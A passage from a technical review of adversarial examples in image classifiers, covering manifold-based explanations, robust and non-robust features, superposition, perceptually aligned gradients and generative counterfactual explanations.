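Here *D* is the number of pixel values, each scaled between 0 and 1. Despite its name, this set differs from the data manifold because it includes every image that is classified confidently, whether or not that image could occur.

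To sample from the set, they run a gradient attack with no size limit, starting from random static and stopping when the probability of class *c* exceeds 0.9. They then estimate the set's dimension from many samples, partly with the participation ratio,

(Σ λⱼ)² / Σ λⱼ²,

where λⱼ is the variance of the samples along their *j*-th principal direction. The ratio is 1 if all the variance is in one direction and *D* if every direction has the same variance.

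For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for the real images of a class. A second method, based on the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours, estimated a dimension of at least 500 for the network's set and about 20 for real images. On ImageNet, the participation ratio was over 130,000 out of 150,528 for the network and about 20 for real images. Results were similar for CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a piece of text. Its set for a string of random letters was as high-dimensional as its set for "a photo of a bedroom", and samples from both looked like static.

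Salvatore and colleagues propose that this is why adversarial examples exist. If the "cat" set fills nearly all of image space, every picture of a dog must be close to it. They illustrate the idea with a simplified model in which the set is a solid ellipsoid of dimension *d*. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is about

(*D* − *d*)/6 + max(0, √(*d*/6) − *R*)²,

where *R* is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The first term comes from the *D* − *d* directions in which the ellipsoid has no width. The image and the ellipsoid's centre are both random, so in each of these directions they differ by 1/6 on average when squared. The second term is the distance left over in the other *d* directions, after subtracting the ellipsoid's typical radius.

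In the simulation for CIFAR-10, the squared distance fell from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for full-dimensional ones. The squared distance between two random images is also roughly 500. The trend supports the argument, but a squared distance of 50 is an L2 distance of about 7, four times the largest change the usual CIFAR-10 limit allows. The simplified model therefore shows why a higher dimension brings the set closer, but not why it comes as close as it does in real networks.

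The participation ratio measures how evenly the samples spread, not the dimension of the set they come from. A network's probabilities change continuously, so if an image scores above the 0.9 threshold, all sufficiently small changes to it do too. Strictly speaking, the set therefore has all 3,072 dimensions for any network that has such an image, including a robust one. The spread of the samples depends on where they start. A million images of pure static would have a measured ratio of about 3,060, the same as the standard network's samples, which had hardly moved from their starting points.

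The comparison with people is also uneven, because the figures of 10 and 20 describe only the photographs in a dataset. People can recognise a cat in a photograph with added static too, and the set of all such pictures has far more than 20 dimensions. The gap between people and networks is probably real, since nobody confidently sees a cat in pure static, but the numbers do not measure both on the same scale.

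The sampling establishes that a very small change to almost any static image can make a standard network classify it as a cat.

### The test on 18 networks

If the hypothesis is right, more robust networks should have lower-dimensional sets that lie further from a random image. Salvatore and colleagues tested both predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 networks with a wide range of robust accuracies. As robust accuracy rose, the participation ratio fell, reaching about 250 for the most robust networks, and the average squared distance from random static to the set rose from nearly zero to about 600. Distances from real photographs of other classes were slightly smaller but followed the same pattern.

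The two predictions are linked because each sample is the starting static plus whatever change the network required. If a network requires little change, its samples stay close to static and their participation ratio is high. A robust network requires a larger change, which can give the samples more in common and lower the ratio. The correlation therefore does not show that a lower dimension causes robustness. Adversarial training could make the required changes larger and thereby lower the measured dimension. An experiment that reduced the dimension directly, without adversarial training, would be a better test of the hypothesis.

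In a network with a robust accuracy of 43.21%, all the classes had participation ratios above 1,390 and the samples looked like noise. In a network with 71.07%, the samples for horse, dog and deer were recognisable, and these classes had ratios of only 80 to 140. Even in the most robust networks, the main directions of variation among the samples matched those of real images only slightly better than chance. Greater robustness makes some of the inputs that a network classifies confidently look realistic, but many still do not.

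### The shape of the boundary

The dimpled manifold model concerns the boundary's shape near the data, whereas the sampling experiments measure only its distance from the data. Paiton and colleagues measured the boundary's curvature in pixel space, without approximating the data manifold. At a point on the boundary, they calculated how sharply it bends in each direction along its surface. The mean curvature is the average of these values and is zero when the boundary is flat.

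One experiment on 50 CIFAR-10 test images compared boundary points between two test images with boundary points between a test image and a nearby adversarial example. The mean curvature was smaller at the points between two test images. Adversarial training flattened the boundary at both kinds of point, but the effect was larger close to the images.

The nearest stretch of boundary, which an attack finds, is therefore a poor guide to the boundary between real images. But a low mean curvature does not prove that the boundary is flat, because positive and negative curvatures can cancel out. At every point examined, the boundary curved one way in some directions and the opposite way in others. A boundary point between two photographs can also be an unrealistic blend of them, so these results are not a direct measurement of the boundary on the data manifold.

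The boundary also curved more along the directions that attacks had found than along random ones, so random probing would miss much of its shape. This is compatible with dimples but does not test for them, because the measurements did not single out directions along the data manifold.

They also counted which wrong classes lay near each image. After adversarial training, these classes became more varied for eight of the ten categories (all but birds and ships) in the main network they studied, but for only six of the ten in a larger network. If adversarial training simply made the boundary follow human ideas of similarity, one might expect an image's neighbours to narrow to a few related classes.

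Their pictures are another reason not to treat pixel distance as a measure of meaning. For an adversarially trained network, a ship altered by an L2 length of 1.12 could pass for a car at first glance, while a horse altered by 1.20 still clearly looked like a horse. A fixed limit on the size of the change can therefore allow a change of meaning in one image but not in another.

### Defences that project inputs onto a manifold

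If most attacks move an image off the manifold, an obvious defence is to move it back. Several defences from 2017 and 2018 tried this with a learned approximation of the manifold. They replaced each image with a similar one that an autoencoder or another generative model could produce, then classified the replacement. This was meant to remove the adversarial noise and keep the object.

Later attacks defeated defences of this kind. Xiao and colleagues note that some defences that project or otherwise preprocess inputs only obscured the gradient. For example, finding the closest generated image can require a long search, and a standard attack cannot easily follow gradients through that search. The attack then fails even though adversarial examples still exist. An attacker who knows about the defence can approximate the missing gradient or use a method that doesn't need gradients.

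Projection also lets on-manifold adversarial examples through. It is part of the system under attack, so an attacker can look for a change that makes it choose the wrong replacement. Newer methods clean the input before classification using diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. These methods also need testing against an attacker who accounts for the cleaning step.

An attacker who can submit any pixel values also has no reason to stay on the manifold. On CIFAR-10, the networks that Xiao and colleagues trained on generator attacks had an accuracy of 3.21% under an ordinary pixel attack. Training on both kinds of attack raised this to 49.77%, and accuracy under the generator attack was 28.54%. A system that has to withstand attackers therefore needs tests both on and off the manifold.

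Defenses against pixel attacks have improved substantially but remain incomplete. In their March 2026 study, Salvatore and colleagues cite a robust accuracy of 71.07% on CIFAR-10, under the usual limit on attack size, for one of the strongest networks they tested. The figure comes from RobustBench, a public leaderboard. The network therefore still fails on about three in ten test images, either under attack or on the original image. The leading methods combine adversarial training with extra images from diffusion models or with penalties for changing the prediction when the input changes slightly. Standard training gives no such protection on ImageNet, where the network that Salvatore and colleagues examined classified 76.52% of ordinary images correctly and none under attack.

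## Training experiments: when worst-case changes do reveal what a model uses

A training experiment can test whether adversarial perturbations, which usually look like noise, have anything to do with how a network classifies ordinary images. If the perturbations are meaningless, a new network trained on them should learn nothing that helps it classify ordinary images.

### Robust and non-robust features

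Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that many perturbations contain patterns that help to classify real images but that people cannot see. They define a feature as any function *g* that turns an input into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. For two classes, *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is:

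- **useful** if the average of *y* · *g*(*x*) is positive;
- **robust** if the average of the minimum of *y* · *g*(*x* + δ), taken over every change δ the attacker may make, is also positive;
- **useful but non-robust** if it is useful but the attacker can make that average negative.

Suppose each input consists of two independent measurements. In class +1, the first has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the second has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. In class −1, the means are −1 and −0.1. Either measurement alone gives the right class 84% of the time. An attacker who can change the first by 0.2 reduces its accuracy only to 79%, but the same change to the second reduces its accuracy to 16%. The second measurement is therefore useful but non-robust.

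Ordinary training favors useful features, whether or not they are robust. The most accurate classifier here multiplies the first measurement by 1 and the second by 10, and is right 92% of the time. The shortest attack on it changes almost only the second measurement, which accounts for 99% of the attack's squared length. The attack correctly shows that the classifier relies on the second measurement, but makes it look much more important than the first, although both contribute equally to the classifier's accuracy.

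### Training on wrongly labelled images

To find out whether real images contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on images that all appear to have the wrong label:

1. Train a standard network on the original images.
2. Choose a target class for each training image, either at random or by a fixed rule, such as "every cat becomes a deer".
3. Use a gradient attack to make a small change to the image, so that the network assigns it to the target class. A person still sees a cat.
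4. Label the altered image with the target class.
5. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images and their new labels.
6. Test the new network on unaltered images with their true labels.

The table shows the accuracy in the last step for CIFAR-10 and for Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with fewer and broader classes.

| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
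| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random target classes | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, target classes set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would be right 10% of the time on CIFAR-10. The fixed rule is a harder test than random targets because the visible content predicts the wrong label. A network that learned only from what people can see would call every real cat a deer and score close to zero. The network that reached 43.7% accuracy must have learned something from the perturbations that also holds for unaltered images.

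The random version is less conclusive. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, explain why with a feature that is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Random labels make this feature useless, but an attack that moves it by 0.1 towards the assigned class creates a weak link between the feature and the label. A new network can learn from this link even though the feature is robust. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that robust features could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy with random targets. The fixed rule avoids this problem because a small attack cannot reverse the much stronger link between a robust feature and the wrong label.

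The experiment also helps distinguish useful features from the unused weights in the geometric theory. In the example with 100 coordinates, suppose we train a new linear classifier on the attacked inputs with swapped labels. The first coordinate is still about 2 or −2 but now predicts the opposite class, so the first weight becomes negative. On real data, where the other coordinates are zero, the new classifier is always wrong. If attacks worked through unused weights, the relabelling experiment would therefore fail, at least for a linear classifier.

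This test is needed because the formal definition cannot make the distinction. In the same example, *x*₁ is a robust feature. The sum *x*₁ + 100*x*₂ equals *x*₁ for every real input, but a tiny change to *x*₂ reverses its sign. The sum therefore meets the definition of a useful, non-robust feature, although it contains no more information about the class than *x*₁ does. Preetum Nakkiran, who published one of several replies, considers the definition vacuous for this reason. Ilyas and colleagues concede that it admits features they did not intend, and rely on the experiment to exclude them.

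In a companion experiment, they tried to remove the non-robust features from the training data. For each training image, they took another random image and adjusted it until it produced the same response in a robust network's last internal layer as the original did. They then gave the adjusted image the original's label. A new network trained on these images in the ordinary way was accurate and fairly robust. When they used a standard network to make the images, the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness. The training data therefore affect vulnerability even when the training method stays the same.

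These results suggest that a noise-like change can produce an off-manifold image and still involve features that matter in real images. A faint pattern that helps to identify cats must vary among real photographs, but a photograph with a dog's visible shape and a cat's faint pattern might never occur. A perturbation that adds the cat pattern to a photograph of a dog would then produce an off-manifold image by combining features that each occur in real data.

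### Perturbations that teach nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built perturbations that fool one network without containing anything a new network could use. The method assumes that several networks trained on the same images will share the useful features but not one another's accidental errors. Nakkiran trained a target network *f* and ten others, *f*₁ to *f*₁₀, that differed only in their random starting weights. The attack then minimised

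loss(*f*(*x′*), target class) + average over *i* of loss(*fᵢ*(*x′*), true class).

The first term makes the target network misclassify the image, and the second keeps the other ten networks classifying it correctly. Nakkiran compared these perturbations with standard ones on CIFAR-10 by measuring how often they also fooled a newly trained network, and then repeated the relabelling experiment. The fixed rule relabelled each image as the next class in the list. In the table, "shifted labels" are the labels a network would give if it had learned only this rule from the images' visible content.

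| Size limit | Perturbation | Also fools a new network | Accuracy after relabelling, true labels | Accuracy after relabelling, shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | Standard | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| L∞ | Nakkiran's | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| L2 | Standard | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| L2 | Nakkiran's | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Both kinds fooled the target network at least 98.6% of the time. But new networks learned nothing useful from Nakkiran's perturbations and relied on the visible content, so they gave real images the shifted labels. An attack can therefore fool a network almost every time without using any feature that helps with real images.

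Engstrom and colleagues reply that they never meant to attribute all adversarial examples to useful features. They add that Nakkiran's perturbations fit a pattern in their own data. When Ilyas and colleagues trained five kinds of network on the relabelled images, the kinds that did best on real images were also those the original attacks fooled most often. If both effects come from shared features, networks should also learn nothing from perturbations that don't transfer, as Nakkiran found.

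Engstrom and colleagues also report that networks trained under the fixed rule learned the non-robust features better than the visible content. Nakkiran's results with standard perturbations agree for the L2 limit (33.2% against 27.3%) but not for L∞ (23.7% against 40.4%). How much a network learns from a perturbation therefore depends on the attack, so the relabelling experiment does not give a fixed figure for how many of a network's decisions rely on invisible features.

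Nakkiran pictures the gradient as the sum of an on-manifold "feature" part and an off-manifold "random" part, with standard attacks following both. The experiment did not measure either part's direction relative to the manifold. The method removes what other networks respond to, which may differ from what lies along the manifold, because networks of the same design might share some off-manifold weaknesses and one network might make its own errors on realistic images.

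Another experiment shows that vulnerability can come from fitting wrong labels rather than from a useful feature, even when no direction in the data is fragile. Nakkiran generated images that were almost uniformly black or white, with slight pixel noise, and gave 10% of them the wrong label. A simple classifier could resist changes of up to 0.9 per pixel on a scale from −1 to 1. A network trained on 10,000 of these images was also robust after one pass through the data. But once it had been trained until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 per pixel was enough to alter its answer for almost every test image.

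Later work has kept both explanations. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls examples that don't use the data's features "adversarial bugs" and treats them as blind spots of one set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) examines whether non-robust features remain useful when a network learns without labels. According to the summary in *Natural Jammers* (2026), these features are shortcuts that help only in training with labels. If so, they still explain the decisions of a classifier trained with labels, but they are not general properties of the objects in the pictures.

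### A geometric reading

Shamir and colleagues give another explanation of the relabelling experiment, based on their dimpled manifold model. In their simplified picture, the original network's boundary runs just below cats and just above guacamole. The attack pushes each cat down through the boundary and each guacamole up through it, so the shifted images form a warped copy of the manifold. In their account, when a new network trains on these images with the swapped labels, its boundary first moves close to the warped copy and then bends to fit the labels. It ends up in nearly the same place as the original boundary, so the new network classifies real cats and real guacamole correctly.

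This would explain the result without non-robust features, although Shamir and colleagues say that the two accounts need not conflict. However, Nakkiran's perturbations also push images across the boundary, and a new network trained on the perturbed images fails on real images. The explanation must therefore depend on which way the images move, not only on whether they cross. A picture with a single vertical direction can't show this, because image space has thousands of directions at right angles to the manifold, and different images could move in unrelated ones. The geometric account must also explain why the new network does not label everything that looks like a cat "guacamole", which would fit the swapped labels too.

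### Superposition

Another explanation is based on superposition. Researchers often describe a layer's internal state as a sum of directions, each representing one feature. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions cannot all be at right angles, and activating one feature also slightly raises or lowers others. This interference is usually small because most features are inactive for any given image, but an attacker can activate many features at once.

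Suppose a layer has two dimensions and must represent four classes, whose directions point right, up, left and down. An input contains evidence of 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 for classes 1 to 4. Opposite directions cancel, so class 1 scores 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 and class 2 scores 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. An attack lowers the evidence for classes 1 and 4 by 0.03 each and raises it for classes 2 and 3 by 0.03 each. Class 1 still has the most evidence, 0.47 against 0.43, but it scores 0.34 while class 2 scores 0.36, so the network chooses class 2. Half of the attack's squared length comes from changing the evidence for classes 3 and 4, which seem to have nothing to do with the error.

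Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, studied larger versions of this task. For a linear network that compresses the input with a matrix *W*ₑ and scores each class *c* with a vector *w_c*, the best small attack from class *s* to class *t* is

δ ∝ *W*ₑᵀ(*w_t* − *w_s*).

Gradient attacks matched this prediction closely, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 would be a perfect match). This is expected, because in a linear network the formula is just the gradient of the difference between the two scores. Removing the superposition gave stronger evidence. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples, because any change that altered the network's answer also altered the true class.

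The account also predicts that if two networks arrange their features in the same way, the same perturbation will fool both. Stevinson and colleagues varied how strongly the input features were correlated, since strong correlations leave a network fewer ways to arrange them. Attacks transferred 5% of the time with uncorrelated features, 33% when the features came in correlated pairs and 98% when correlations linked all the classes. Attacks can therefore transfer because networks share side effects of how they store features, not only because they share a useful pattern that people have overlooked.

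Their tests on images used vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, with a narrow layer added before the final scores. They measured how strongly each attack pushed towards classes other than the original and the target, and correlated this with the interference between the class vectors. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. The two-dimensional layer also reduced accuracy from 89.3% to 58.7%, so that network is not very realistic. In networks without a narrow layer, stronger weight decay cut the number of dimensions in use from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79. This does not contradict the theory in which weight decay removes unused weights, because the correlation concerns the pattern of an attack, not how easily it succeeds.

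Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue more broadly that superposition contributes to adversarial vulnerability. They trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. Making features active less often increased superposition, because rarely active features are easier to pack together, and the networks became more vulnerable. Adversarial training reduced both. Networks trained without it had, on average, about twice as much interference between features as networks trained with it.

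Gorton and Lewis could not directly control superposition in a ResNet18, a much larger image network trained on ImageNet. They used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's internal state as a combination of a few active features from a long list. The autoencoders reconstructed the states of robust networks more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. In a late layer, a strong attack also raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351.

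Both results fit superposition, but they also fit other explanations. A robust network may be easier to reconstruct because it has stopped using non-robust features and so has fewer features to represent. Any unusual image might activate more features than a photograph, so the increase should be compared with the effect of random noise of the same size. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) also reports that adversarial training does not always reduce superposition. The number of features can grow when the task is simple relative to the network's capacity, and it shrinks when the task is demanding.

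Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. Nakkiran's black and white images also suggest that it is not necessary, since a network needs only one feature to tell them apart. Superposition can also explain why a new network can learn from a perturbation that looks like noise. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the perturbation mixes many useful features that are unrelated except for their interference. Stevinson and colleagues expect such perturbations to be off-manifold, because natural images do not activate features in those combinations.

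### Attacks on robust models

Adversarial training affects what a worst-case change looks like. With a standard network, following the gradient towards another class adds what looks like noise. Switching the prediction of an adversarially trained network takes a larger change, which often adds shapes and colours that people associate with the new class. Researchers call this property perceptually aligned gradients and have used it to generate rough images with only a classifier.

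Ilyas and colleagues derive a simple version of the effect for two classes with normally distributed data, and their formula for the enlarged variances that adversarial training produces is the one Xiao and colleagues also used. Applying this formula with its constant *L* set to 10 changes the classifier's weights in the two-measurement example from 1 and 10 to about 0.84 and 0.73. The angle between the gradient and the line joining the two class averages falls from 79° to 35°. An attack that follows the gradient now looks more like a real difference between the classes, but the classifier's accuracy falls from 92% to 86%.

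The dimpled manifold model gives a geometric reason. Adversarial training makes the dimples deeper, so the decision boundary is further away in off-manifold directions. The gradient then has a larger component along the manifold. Shamir and colleagues note that off-manifold attacks still exist and only have to move the input a little further.

### Off-manifold robustness

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, propose that the gradients look meaningful because robust networks respond less to off-manifold changes than to on-manifold ones. To define this, they add a small random change *u* to an input and let *u*_off be the part at right angles to the manifold. A model *f* is off-manifold robust to degree ρ if

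average of (*f*(*x* + *u*_off) − *f*(*x*))² / average of (*f*(*x* + *u*) − *f*(*x*))² ≤ ρ.

A value near 0 means that the off-manifold part of the noise hardly affects the output. They define the alignment of the gradient in a similar way:

‖∇*f*(*x*) − ∇_on *f*(*x*)‖² / ‖∇*f*(*x*)‖² ≤ ρ,

where ∇_on *f*(*x*) is the part of the gradient along the manifold. If the ratio is 0, the gradient lies entirely in the tangent space.

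Their first theorem proves that the two properties are the same for very small, normally distributed noise. Noise *u* changes the output by about ∇*f* · *u*. If the noise has variance σ² in every direction, the average squared change is σ²‖∇*f*‖². The off-manifold noise contributes σ²‖∇_off *f*‖² of this, where ∇_off *f* is the off-manifold part of the gradient. Dividing this contribution by the total cancels σ² and leaves the second ratio. The theorem turns a question about gradients into one about robustness, but it does not explain why training should produce either property.

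Srinivas and colleagues consider a Bayes-optimal classifier, which knows the true probability of every class. They divide each image into a signal, which helps identify the class, and a distractor, which is independent of it. When classifying cats and dogs, the animal is the signal and the background is the distractor, if cats and dogs appear in front of the same backgrounds. Their second theorem is that the gradient of a Bayes-optimal classifier lies along the "signal manifold". This is because the classifier's probabilities depend only on how likely the image is under each class. The gradients of those likelihoods run along the data manifold, and the distractor's contribution cancels because it is the same for every class.

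The theorem needs an extra assumption because class probabilities are undefined off the manifold, where no data occur. Srinivas and colleagues use a slightly noisy version of the data distribution, which covers the whole space. The unused weights in the 100-coordinate example show why it would not be enough for the model to be optimal on real data alone.

Bordt and colleagues prove a similar result for a two-layer network. They construct a task in which the classifier with the widest margin makes no test errors, but its gradient is tangent to the manifold for almost half of the inputs and perpendicular to it for almost half. High accuracy therefore does not guarantee a meaningful gradient.

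Robust training provides the missing pressure, even though it treats all directions alike. One method adds a penalty on the length of the gradient, which splits into two parts:

loss on the data + λ‖∇_on *f*‖² + λ‖∇_off *f*‖².

Reducing a model's on-manifold sensitivity makes it harder for the model to tell real images apart, which conflicts with minimizing the loss on the data. Training should remove off-manifold sensitivity first because doing so creates no such conflict. For a linear model on flat data, weight decay removes all of it by removing the unused weights. Srinivas and colleagues have no proof for deep networks and rely on experiments.

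### Measuring alignment

They trained ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 with three kinds of robust training, each at many strengths. They approximated the tangent space with an autoencoder, as Shamir and colleagues did, and measured how much the output changed after random perturbations of the input along the approximate manifold and at right angles to it.

Measuring how meaningful a gradient looks was harder. A Bayes-optimal classifier's gradient would be the ideal comparison, but nobody has one. Srinivas and colleagues used a diffusion model to estimate the score, ∇ log *p*(*x* | *y*), which is the direction in which an image becomes more typical of its class. They then compared the network's gradient with the score using LPIPS, a measure of visual similarity based on the internal states of another image network. The results fell into three regimes:

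| Regime | Response to off-manifold changes | Response to on-manifold changes | Accuracy | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | Strong | Normal | High | Mostly noise |
| Bayes-aligned robustness | Weak | Almost unchanged | Still high | Most similar to the score |
| Excessive robustness | Weak | Also weak | Falls sharply | Less similar again |

The network's sensitivity to changes off the manifold fell first, and accuracy dropped only when sensitivity to changes along the manifold fell too. This order supports the argument about the gradient penalty. It also means more robustness is not always better for explanations. Networks trained on ImageNet pictures reduced to 64 by 64 pixels showed the same rise and fall in similarity.

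A classifier's gradient should not match the score exactly, which weakens the comparison. The gradient of log *p*(*y* | *x*) equals the score minus ∇ log *p*(*x*), the direction that makes the image more typical in general. The score can therefore highlight a background that has no bearing on the class. A gradient similar to the score resembles real image structure, but it may not pick out the structure that separates the classes.

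An experiment with a known distractor is a better test of this. Srinivas and colleagues added the letter "A" to pictures of handwritten digits, where it carried no information about the digit. They put noise on either the digit or the letter and measured how much the output changed. A standard network already responded less to noise on the letter, and the difference was much greater for a robust network. But plain digits have no distractor, and in a large collection of varied photographs the background often helps to identify the class. In such datasets, even the ideal gradient would highlight most of the image.

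### Tangent directions and feature attributions

Bordt and colleagues likewise ask whether a feature attribution is more meaningful when it runs along the manifold. On their generated handwritten digits, a standard network's gradient had an average tangent share of 0.31, compared with 0.1 for a random direction. Adversarial training raised it to 0.68. Several popular attribution methods also had a higher tangent share than the raw gradient. For example, multiplying the gradient by the input gave 0.40.

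These are shares of length. Squaring them suggests that about 10% of the standard gradient's squared length and about 46% of the robust gradient's squared length were on the manifold. By this measure, slightly more than half of the robust gradient was still off-manifold.

During training, the tangent share started at the random level, rose quickly, and then fell as the standard network fitted the labels more closely. Adversarial training prevented this decline. The early rise occurred even with random labels, so a network can pick up some of the manifold's structure without learning anything about the classes.

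Bordt and colleagues then showed people pairs of attributions without telling them what the pictures were. In 580 of 600 comparisons between the tangent and normal parts of an attribution, participants judged the tangent part more structured, and they never chose the normal part. In 217 of 300 comparisons on CIFAR-10, they judged that the gradient multiplied by the input highlighted the object better than the plain gradient did, and they chose the plain gradient in 36. The average tangent share was 0.43 for the gradient multiplied by the input and 0.27 for the plain gradient.

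The participants judged how the attributions looked, but could not tell whether the attributions described the network correctly. Bordt and colleagues point out that even a random vector in the tangent space looks structured, despite having no connection to the network. They therefore treat alignment with the manifold as necessary but not sufficient for an explanation. An attribution must also depend on the model, which researchers can check by randomising the network's weights and seeing whether the attribution changes.

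A standard benchmark does not detect this problem. It removes the pixels that an attribution ranks as important, trains a new network and measures how far accuracy falls. On the generated digits, a ranking based only on the tangent space scored better than every attribution method tested. The benchmark can therefore give a high score to a ranking that describes the data well but uses no information about the network being explained.

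Bordt and colleagues go further and argue that the part of an attribution at right angles to the manifold is not an explanation, even if it strongly affects the model. This is reasonable if an explanation must be something a person can understand. But it excludes the directions that caused nearly all of an attack's effect in the splitting experiments by Shamir and colleagues.

### Which model the explanation describes

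A robust network's clear gradient describes that network, not the standard one it might replace. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) compares gradient maps for a robust and a non-robust network trained on the same medical images, and the robust network's map is more anatomically meaningful. If a hospital made decisions with the standard network but showed doctors the robust network's map, the doctors would see plausible evidence that the standard network may not have used. In the two-measurement example, the robust classifier weights the measurements roughly equally, while the standard one weights the second ten times as heavily as the first.

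Robust and standard networks can also disagree without an attack. *Natural Jammers* identifies unmodified test images on which robust networks outperform standard ones, and attributes the difference to non-robust features that mislead the standard networks. On such images, an explanation from the robust network could justify a decision that the standard network did not make.

Ilyas and colleagues similarly argue that as long as a model relies on non-robust features, its explanations cannot be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. To make explanations clearer, researchers therefore have to change how they train the model, not just how they display its gradient. A hospital could use the robust network for its decisions as well as its explanations. The gradient would then describe the model that makes the decisions, though those decisions would probably be less accurate.

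Even then, a large change can produce images well outside the range of real ones, as it often did when Salvatore and colleagues sampled from robust networks. Such networks are usually only 60% to 70% confident on the CIFAR-10 test images they classify correctly, so a search that continues until the network is 90% confident goes past the level for most real images.

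## Generated counterfactuals: searching for explanations along the manifold

Adversarial training makes a network's gradients easier to understand by changing the network. To explain an existing network, one can instead restrict the search for counterfactuals, usually by adjusting a generative model's latent codes rather than the pixels. Every candidate image is then one the generative model can produce.

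### Gradient ascent on codes

Dombrowski and colleagues made the blond-haired portrait with a normalizing flow, a generative network *g* that runs in both directions. It turns each code into one image and each image back into one code, which requires codes as long as the images. Training adjusts the flow until codes drawn from a normal distribution come out as realistic images. The search for a counterfactual then has four steps:

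1. Convert the original image to its code, *z* = *g*⁻¹(*x*).
2. Compute the gradient of the target class's score with respect to the code.
3. Take a small step along it, replacing *z* by *z* + λ∇_z *fₜ*(*g*(*z*)).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the classifier gives the decoded image *g*(*z*) a score above 0.99 for the target class.

A flow can produce any image, including static, so searching through its codes does not strictly rule anything out. It changes how far each step goes in each direction. Let *J* be the matrix of the flow's derivatives, which records how much each pixel value changes when each number in the code changes. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the code is *J*ᵀ∇*fₜ*(*x*). Decoding a small step along this gradient multiplies it by *J*, so the image becomes approximately

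*x* + λ · *JJ*ᵀ · ∇*fₜ*(*x*).

An ordinary attack takes the step λ∇*fₜ*(*x*), so the two searches differ only by the matrix *JJ*ᵀ. Dombrowski and colleagues describe *JJ*ᵀ as the inverse of an induced metric, which measures a change to an image by how far its code has to move. When a large change in the code barely alters the image, *JJ*ᵀ has small entries and shrinks the step.

In the earlier 100-coordinate example, the last 99 coordinates have noise of standard deviation 0.01. A flow could model this by leaving the first number of the code unchanged and multiplying the others by 0.01. *JJ*ᵀ then multiplies the last 99 entries of the gradient by 0.0001. For the classifier whose weights are all 1, the shortest attack on (2, 0, …, 0) lowers every coordinate by 0.02. The search through codes lowers the first coordinate by 1.98 and each of the others by only 0.0002. The off-manifold share of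 the step's squared length falls from 99% to about one part in a million.

Their main theorem generalises this effect. It assumes that real data fill a layer of thickness δ around the manifold, and that the flow's images have almost the same distribution as real ones. Nearly all typical codes must then decode to images inside the layer. Since these codes spread over a fixed range, the flow has to compress that range to a thickness of δ in the normal directions, so its derivatives in those directions shrink with δ. *J* appears twice in *JJ*ᵀ, so the entries for those directions shrink roughly as δ². As δ approaches zero, only the part of the gradient along the manifold remains.

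The premise is hard to check for real images. Training reduces the mismatch between the two distributions, but the training loss equals that mismatch only up to an unknown constant, so we can't tell from the loss how small the mismatch is. The theorem also covers only the direction of each step, so a long search can still follow the manifold into regions where real data are rare.

A second theorem covers autoencoders and generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator trains against another network that tries to distinguish its output from real images. Their codes usually have far fewer dimensions than the images, so changing a code cannot move the image in most pixel directions. The theorem assumes that the generator can reproduce every real image, but practical generators cannot. When Dombrowski and colleagues used a GAN for portraits, it failed to reproduce one person's arm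 properly. Backgrounds also changed in the reconstructions, and they changed more in the counterfactuals.

One experiment used a helix, the points (sin *t*, cos *t*, *t*) with *t* between −4 and 4, where the distance to the manifold could be measured exactly. The lower half was one class and the upper half the other. Across 1,000 successful searches, the median distance from the end point to the helix was 2.34 for gradient ascent on the coordinates and 0.01 for gradient ascent on the codes. The helix is only 2 wide, so the search on the coordinates typically ended far from it.

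### Digits, faces and chest X-rays

Dombrowski and colleagues searched for image counterfactuals that turned handwritten 4s into 9s, "not blond" portraits into "blond" ones, and healthy chest X-rays into X-rays with an enlarged heart. The search reached 99% confidence for 498 of 500 digits, 496 of 500 portraits and 990 of 1,000 X-rays. The gap at the top of the 4 closed into a loop, while the slant and stroke width stayed the same. The centre of the X-rays brightened, which made the heart look larger.

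Counterfactuals are farther from the original than adversarial examples in pixel distance, but closer when distance is measured between codes. The average code distance from the original portrait was 138 for counterfactuals and 474 for adversarial examples. For digits the gap was much smaller, at 35 and 42. A flow therefore provides a distance under which the blond-haired portrait is closer to the original than the noisy one, though Freiesleben's objection that such a distance does not match human judgement applies.

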